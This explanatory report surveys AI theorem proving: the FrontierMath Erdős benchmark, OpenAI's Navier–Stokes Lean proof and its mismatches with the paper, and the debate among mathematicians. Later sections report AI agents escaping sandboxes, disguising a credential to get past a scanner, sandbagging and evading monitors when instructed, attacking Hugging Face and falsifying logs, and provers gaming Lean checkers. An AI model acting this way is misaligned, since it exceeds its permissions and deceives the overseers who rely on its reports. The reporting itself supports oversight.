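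Tao's example of better evidence is First Proof, which tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but never posted online. In its second round, the organizers ran four systems themselves and had 30 experts referee the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The solutions were in English, so First Proof tested mathematics without also requiring the systems to write Lean. But the experts have to repeat their work for every new model, and every problem had a known solution with a short proof, which an important open problem may lack.

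### How FrontierMath Erdős works

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to address most of Tao's concerns. Every model attempts the same open problems with the same harness and budget, and the developers report the failures. Bloom had previously criticized the use of his website as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For this test, he chose those he considered the hardest and most interesting, and included a problem only if a human solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that caliber before August 2026.

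The benchmark has 68 conjectures, drawn from 65 numbered problems. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Fifty of the formal statements come from Formal Conjectures. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom checked them against the originals. At launch, Epoch AI cautioned that its team members were not Lean experts and said it was seeking further review.

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each value. A proof of one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could raise a model's score by more than four percentage points.

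The harness is a general coding agent. The model gets a shell, a text editor, and a tool that shows how much time and money it has left. It can start subagents, save notes, and keep a to-do list. Its container holds Lean, Mathlib, Python, the computer algebra system SageMath, and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The container has no network access, so the model can't look up a recent solution or contact anyone.

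The model has full shell access and could tamper with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, but this would not affect the verdict. Only its Lean code leaves the container, and comparator checks that code in a second container with clean copies of everything.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The subagents and the library of papers may not matter much. On OEIS Open, a benchmark built from the conjectures that DeepMind had translated for AlphaProof Nexus, neither improved on a basic loop with few tools. The developers kept both in case later models could use them better.

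### Two solutions in 68 attempts

The first run compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet public. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

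Astra was able to exceed the uniform $300 budget because OpenAI hadn't published its prices and the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterward and removed a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. This correction can't fully recreate the intended test, because the budget tool still showed about $140 remaining when Astra had spent the full $300, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

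A score of two against zero is also weak evidence on its own. If two equally good models solved two of these problems between them, one model would have both about half the time. Repeated attempts provide better evidence that Astra was ahead. The developers ran it again on most of the problems, often with larger budgets or a different setup, and it solved five in at least one attempt:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
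|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. The other models each failed on both, which would be unlikely if they were as capable as Astra.

Spending more helped to a limited extent. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems without solving any. Problems 548 and 571 each took three attempts to solve, so a few of the others might still be solved with more attempts, but there is no sign yet that repetition would be enough for most of them.

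### Two of Astra's disproofs

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. He traced it to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which different subsets always have different sums. The powers of two form such sets. For example, the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} give the sums from 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

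The largest member of the first set is 8/16, or 50%, of 2ⁿ, and the largest member of the second is 7/16, or about 44%. The best previous construction had reduced the fraction to about 22%. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like if *n* is large enough, which disproves the conjecture. Its proof uses a series of matrices whose determinants approach zero, and derives the sets from them. It doesn't show how large *n* has to be for a given fraction, although Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could supply this. Bloom found the proof easier to understand after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

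Problem 74 concerns infinite networks that are nearly bipartite, meaning that you can remove a few connections from any finite part and then color its points with two colors so that connected points never match. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colors, even if the number of connections to remove was very small. Astra proved that three colors are always enough if that number grows slowly enough with the size of the part.

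The Lean theorem states only that some sufficiently slow rate of growth exists, but Astra's argument appears to establish a specific rate, log *n* / log log *n*, which is more useful to a mathematician. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that experts still have to digest all five proofs and write proper papers about them. After a first look, they think Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments.

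### Results since the first run

People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, according to Epoch AI's running list. This count includes solutions from the developers' extra attempts and from elsewhere, many of them from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs, so it isn't a benchmark score for any model. The models the developers had evaluated by then had published training cutoffs no later than June 2026, so none could have learned these solutions in training. Future models may have seen them. The developers can still compare those models fairly on problems that were unsolved at the models' training cutoffs, but each comparison will use fewer problems.

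### No specialized prover took part

All five entrants in the first run were general models, and none could call a trained prover through the harness. The results therefore can't show that general models are better than specialized provers on hard open problems. Aristotle, AxiomProver or Seed-Prover might have solved none of the 68 problems, or two different ones.

The more useful missing test would let a general model call a trained prover. A failed attempt on this benchmark can mean that the model found no argument, or that it found one but reached the spending limit while writing the Lean. The unit distance proof has 1.2 million lines of Lean, which would cost about $28,000 at the estimated list price per line of the Fermat run. That is over 90 times the benchmark's limit, so a model could find a similar proof and still score zero.

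A trained prover could help if formalization is the obstacle, but it would probably do little if the model produces no good idea to formalize. Both seem to happen in the tests of AlphaProof Nexus, where AlphaProof seemed to help on problem 125 but couldn't compensate for a weak general model. Running the benchmark again with and without a trained prover, at the same total cost, would measure how much the prover helps. Experts could also read the transcripts of the failed attempts and count how many contain a correct argument that never became a Lean proof.

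Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though mathematicians would often regard such a result as the last word on the conjecture. Some of the conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case neither specialized provers nor general agents could solve them.

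## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the limits of a Lean certificate

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof that it described as solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. An unreleased general model had found the argument. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness". A month later, three researchers showed that parts of the Lean proof use different arguments from the paper.

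The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity, and *f* any outside force. The open question was whether an initially smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can, even if the fluid starts at rest, the force is smooth, and the energy stays finite. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up.

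The force *f* has to stay smooth, which makes the problem harder than it looks. It is easy to choose a velocity that becomes infinite and solve the first equation for *f*, but that force would normally become infinite too. In OpenAI's construction, the other terms in that equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that *f* stays smooth. The proof also has to show that the same force couldn't produce a different flow that stays smooth.

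The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one solves it. In statements A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth. In C and D, flows with a suitable force can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which leaves open what happens without a force, the question many mathematicians care about more. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this route to the prize a controversial loophole. Lean can't settle the dispute over which question was worth asking. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

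### 10,000 agents and 88 hours

OpenAI says little about the model except that it is significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and had been in training since August 28. The company mentions no component trained specifically for formal proof, although the model's training data may well have included Lean code. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet, and OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them.

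The effort began on September 1, after OpenAI heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Staff gave the open Millennium problems to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Staff also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, without using an outside force.

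People then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched to a newer version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as Claude's Fermat run.

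These figures don't show that the problem needed so many agents. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown estimated that the multi-agent setup contributed less than 10% of the success, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese news report that draws on Scientific American. He acknowledged that nobody had run the expensive comparisons needed to measure its contribution.

OpenAI may also have benefited from other people's work. The rumors were about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on work he had done with the company's products. OpenAI denied using his data but at first could not rule out that de-identified data from their usage had helped improve its models. Two days later, it said that his prompts from the previous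 two months could not have influenced the result. A Lean proof can't help settle this dispute either, because it doesn't record where the ideas came from.

OpenAI's agents produced an argument in ordinary mathematical language. After the search, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean. In AlphaProof Nexus, by contrast, Lean checked every edit during the search, so the proof was already formalized and verified when the agents found it.

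### Where the paper and the code differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the code. They distinguish translating a written proof into Lean from using it as a guide to prove the theorem in Lean. In the second case, an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

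They illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the successful check did not confirm the original argument.

The first difference they found in OpenAI's work is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an operation N⁻¹, which reverses differentiation in one fixed direction, applied to functions that repeat in two directions. It limits how large the result and its first *m* derivatives can be:

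$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The paper's version requires a bound on four extra derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. The paper splits F into waves with frequencies *k*. If F has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave falls off like |*k*| to the power −(*m* + 4). Taking *m* derivatives of the result adds *m* to the exponent, and N⁻¹ adds at most one more. That leaves |*k*|⁻³, which has a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean code instead uses a general lemma based on a sum of fourth powers, which requires one more derivative.

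The paper's count works, so this difference does not indicate an error. F is also smooth, so it has as many derivatives as either version requires. But Lean has certified only the weaker estimate.

The second difference goes further. To show that the force allows only one flow, the proof supposes that there are two and shows that the difference between them, *w*, is zero. One step limits the effect of the pressure difference near the edge of a region of radius R. Let B measure the size of *w* in the region and A how sharply it varies. In both versions, the limit is a constant times a sum, and both sums include B to the power 3/4 divided by R to the power 7/4. The rest of the sum differs:

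$$\text{Paper: } \frac{B\sqrt{B}+\sqrt{B}}{R} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \left(1+\sqrt{B}\right)\frac{AR+1}{R^2}$$

Only the Lean bound depends on A, and Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the paper's bound from it. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's may fail at a negligible set of times.

The proofs of the two bounds also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses an easier case of that theorem and compensates with an inequality involving derivatives, which introduces A. This may have saved GPT-6 Astra from formalizing the full theorem.

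Such departures are common and can be useful. Chen and colleagues, who developed Turing Agent, found that their agents often replaced a construction with one that made the rest of the proof easier. For example, where a proof needs a number at least as large as both A and B, an agent might use A + B + 1 instead of the larger of the two. The developers recommend allowing such replacements, which makes sense if the goal is to prove a theorem. The replacements are a problem only when someone presents the result as a check of the original text.

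Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help find the differences. When they named a lemma or bound and said they were worried about the translation, the model described the mismatch in about three minutes. That doesn't show the model would find such problems without being told where to look, and people still had to check its answers. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to discover the mismatch, and that OpenAI has confirmed it.

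### What the Lean proof still establishes

None of this refutes the theorem, as long as the final Lean statement correctly expresses the Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. He and his coauthors don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong.

OpenAI replies that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is possible, but Lean has certified only the proof in the code, and mathematicians are trying to read the one in the paper. They have to referee the paper like any other, at least wherever it departs from the code.

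In this case, Lean verification shows more about the written proof than the study's title suggests, because Lean has checked any lemma in the paper that matches one in the code. The study documents two mismatches, but nobody has published a count of how many of the paper's steps match. OpenAI could make the certificate much more useful by listing the Lean version of each numbered result and explaining any differences.

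Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook defines a number as the smallest *n* for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, no such number exists. Deciding whether one exists is harder in general than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns zero when the set is empty, so a careless translation compiles even if the number doesn't exist.

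This limit applies to a translator that must handle every possible text. It is weak evidence about how often a good one will fail on ordinary papers, which usually prove that the objects they define exist. A translator could also require that proof before continuing.

A failure at Meta is better evidence of the practical danger. In spring 2026, the company claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. One member of the Lean community examined a book for which Meta had reported a 56% success rate and found no accurate statements. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the Lean statements matched the books. Because the formal statements were wrong, the proofs didn't establish the intended theorems. In the Navier–Stokes case, by contrast, the known mismatches are in intermediate steps.

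OpenAI's models wrote the argument, the paper and the code, so nobody had to understand the proof before the company released it. IT之家 reports growing agreement among experts that the proof only superficially resembles earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and that OpenAI may not have fully understood what its model had done. A mathematician formalizing a proof by hand would probably notice if the code departed from the written argument. When models write everything, a passing Lean check shows only that the code proves the formal statement, and any agreement between the code and the paper needs separate evidence.

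### 722 manuscripts at once

On October 6, the day the study appeared, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same internal model. They cover 372 families of results, where a family may include a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Some of the families contain only partial progress, so the ratio of families to problems, about 9%, isn't a success rate.

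Only 127 of the 372 came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times (2026), so readers had only the written argument for the rest. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors, and promised to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public.

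OpenAI also said it would add more Lean proofs over time. Chen and colleagues examined the 121 computer science problems in the collection and found that all but 22 had full Lean proofs. That proportion was far above the overall one in early October, either because OpenAI had added proofs by then or because this field was easier to formalize. Turing Agent, running DeepSeek models, completed three of the missing proofs, one of which needed about a hundred intermediate claims. Outsiders can therefore do some of the checking without access to OpenAI's model.

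Outsiders can't check much about how the model found the results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families and an average computing cost, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the cost of each problem. OpenAI also released no data on which problems the model failed to solve.

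OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, which would be a striking change from the 10,000 agents of September. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Exceptions to the standard procedure included a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

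### The mathematicians' objections

Many mathematicians worried more that nobody could learn from the proofs than that the proofs were wrong. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a Brown University mathematician who uses AI in his own research, said of the Navier–Stokes proof that "the paper is not written for humans". He thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

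Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medalists published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is a means to conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. By October, 28 medalists and more than 8,000 others had signed the letter, Hindustan Times reported.

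The objection has some merit even if every theorem is correct. An open problem attracts people who develop new methods while trying to solve it, and an unreadable solution may end that work without supplying a method. But knowing the answer saves people from trying to prove something false, and readable explanations can follow, as they did for Erdős problem 728.

OpenAI responded by helping to set up an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the letter. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group asked AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing cost, and avoid turning mathematical breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company drew on this advice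 for the October release, will improve its citations and exposition, and will fund conferences on the results.

The group's most far-reaching request was that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI refused. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the company as saying it needs such tests to develop tools for mathematics and other sciences faster. OpenAI had already said the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal work, so mathematicians can influence how the company publishes results but not which problems it attempts.

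### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. They included a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, not just three, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and much of computer science relies on it to argue that other problems are hard. OpenAI released the model's output for both results, and at the end of October experts were only beginning to work out what they meant.

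The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The corresponding Millennium problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI says its model has proved existence, but the company has not released the 1,147-page proof. It has left the decision to release it to a committee of five physicists, who first want to be convinced that the proof is correct.

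Holding back a doubtful proof may spare other people wasted effort, but outsiders cannot assess the claim until the committee releases it. At a Royal Society meeting on October 29, mathematicians criticized this kind of secrecy, and Buzzard said the AI companies were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reported. A Lean proof could help the committee avoid checking every page by hand. Somebody would first have to write a formal definition of what it means for the theory to exist, and experts in the subject would still have to judge whether that definition is right.

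## The same general models outside mathematics

GPT-6 Astra, which formalized OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, was the only model to solve any problem in the first run of FrontierMath Erdős. It is also very good at breaking into computers, and it is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework.

### Astra's cybersecurity rating

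A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

The evidence on Astra comes from OpenAI's own tests, described in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a web browser. The benchmark results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one most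 customers get.

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later, but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

Meanwhile, the same model had been doing mathematics. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal version of Astra formalized in Lean its own ten results from August 1. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at Sol's prices. The model may be so good at both jobs because both suit training by trial and error, since an attack either works or fails and Lean either accepts or rejects a proof.

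Anthropic and Google assess Claude and Gemini under their own frameworks, which have different thresholds. OpenAI's rating therefore can't show whether Astra is more dangerous than the Claude model behind the Fermat proof or the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus.

A capability rating also doesn't measure how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its permissions better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage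 tasks.

Astra was instructed to carry out those evasions, so they don't show that it hides things during ordinary work. They still matter for long proof runs like the Fermat one, where people have to rely on automatic monitoring.

### The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that the internal general-purpose model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture also broke its rules. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's safety tests had not caught.

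In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which say to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, got out, and made the submission.

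OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, and the model had conflicting instructions about where to post. Neither fact excuses how the model reached the public internet, because the sandbox clearly showed that OpenAI didn't want it to.

In another case, closer to what could go wrong in mathematics, the model was trying to solve a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it recognized a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of problem it was. A proving agent with similar access could copy somebody's unpublished proof, and Lean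 would accept it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can stop it, since a series of steps can add up to something forbidden even if each step looks harmless.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model's commands froze and it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop. The attempt failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access under monitoring and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

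The post shows that the model OpenAI used for its landmark proof about the unit distance conjecture would work around restrictions on other tasks. It describes no misconduct during the work on the conjecture.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI traced a much more serious incident to its own agents. Between July 11 and 13, the agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

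OpenAI had asked the agents to complete ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It gave the agents no internet access and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

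Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for each other and then a way onto the internet. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among these 198.

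OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and a colleague from Redwood Research spend six days at the company investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

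Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it or attacking anyone. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got the flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

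OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two explanations are compatible if agents first looked for answers and then for a way to get the scorer to accept them. OpenAI agrees that beliefs about the scorer led many agents to keep going for days after they had the correct flag.

METR's conclusions are somewhat uncertain. The investigators lacked a complete record of the activity, and the transcripts were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran, though only on a small scale.

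An internal research model drove most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's account doesn't connect the internal model with the unit distance proof or any other mathematical result, and OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved. Sol, which people use for mathematics, was one of the four models that solved nothing in the first run of FrontierMath Erdős, so failing to solve hard open problems doesn't indicate that a model is harmless.

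Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical, and left. Others objected to particular tactics, such as emailing the owner of a dataset to request access.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of many models in training, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

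### What carries over to a proving agent

None of these tasks was a proof. Unlike an agent that fills in a `sorry`, the ExploitGym agents had instructions to attack software. OpenAI also later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the public ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions.

The choice of model matters too. OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets outside the assigned one. It reports that Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra solved some of the tasks legitimately. Both models ran without active safeguards. These figures don't predict how often a proving agent would misbehave, but they show that a more capable model doesn't always behave worse.

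A long proof run does resemble ExploitGym in that the agent persists on a task that may be impossible, with an automatic checker at the end. Astra failed on most of the Erdős problems even after repeated attempts. A prover can legitimately finish by disproving a false statement, an option the ExploitGym agents lacked. If the statement is true but too hard, the agent can only keep trying until its budget runs out, unless its developers have taught it to stop. OpenAI says it is now training its models to report broken tasks and to stop safely when they can't make progress.

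Persistence also makes these agents useful. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe the Hugging Face attack as days of sustained, coordinated work and ask what similar agents would do with a worthwhile problem. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas, including thermodynamics and catalysis. Sol produced some of the results. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that checking everything would take months.

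Network access varies widely between proving systems. In FrontierMath Erdős, agents have a shell and preinstalled software but no network connection. The ExploitGym sandboxes also had no direct internet access, but agents could reach an internal service for installing software and escaped through it. A container without such a service gives an agent much less to attack. The agents in the Fermat run, by contrast, needed a network connection and exchanged messages as part of their work, so a monitor would have to distinguish forbidden communication from ordinary communication.

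### Cheating during Lean work

Developers have published little about misconduct by agents during Lean work. The documented cases are much milder than the Hugging Face attack and involve the proof file or the software that checks it. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), a study of tools for agents that work in Lean and Rocq, reports that agents sometimes tried to make the test software record a success when they hadn't finished the task. The researchers responded with a check much like comparator's. It also bans additional imports, because they could hide a changed definition.

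Developers of specialized provers also guard against cheating. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Meituan trained for formal proof. In tests, the developers checked that each proof still addressed the original theorem, so that the model couldn't alter its goal or pass off a fake proof. This check doesn't show how often the model tried to cheat.

Reinforcement learning could encourage cheating wherever the proof checker has a flaw. Before Lean version 4.20.0, a bug in `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a useful lemma, could make it report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof of the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses this bug to warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Meituan's experience supports this prediction. A submitted file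 can also switch off kernel checking while it compiles, so comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

Other papers treat cheating as a risk without reporting that it happened. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), for example, notes that an agent may cheat by weakening the theorem, leaving a `sorry` or adding an axiom, and its prover blocks all three.

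Cheating can also be hard to distinguish from a clumsy repair. Agents in the CLEVER tests and the plasma project weakened theorems by adding assumptions, but Numina-Lean-Agent correctly repaired a false lemma in the same way. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the new statement with the intended one.

None of these cases involved leaving a sandbox or attacking another system. That is only weak evidence that proving agents don't do these things, because developers usually publish checks on the proof and say little about what the agents did while producing it. OpenAI has published how often its monitors flagged Astra in simulated coding tasks. Similar figures from a long proof run would be more informative about agents' conduct than another check of the finished theorem.

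## Criteria for calling a system narrow, applied to the cases

Lawmakers, AI researchers and treaty drafters have tried to distinguish narrow AI from general AI. Their definitions depend on different properties, so the same prover can be narrow under one definition but not another.

### Definitions in law and theory

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines in Article 3(63). Such a model shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many different products. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts this with a specialized model, which developers train for one narrowly defined task, such as finding faulty components on a production line.

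The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough criterion. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, including computer code, or generate images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, and they allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if it can do little else.

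AlphaProof needs this exception. Its network has 3 billion parameters and processed about 15 trillion tokens in its first phase of training, counting repeats. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

$$6 \times (3\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) \approx 2.7\times10^{23}$$

Half that figure would exceed the threshold, without counting reinforcement learning. AlphaProof also writes code, which counts as language. So AlphaProof, the clearest example of a narrow prover, looks like a general-purpose model by both parts of the criterion. It presumably still falls outside the definition, for the same reason as the transcription model.

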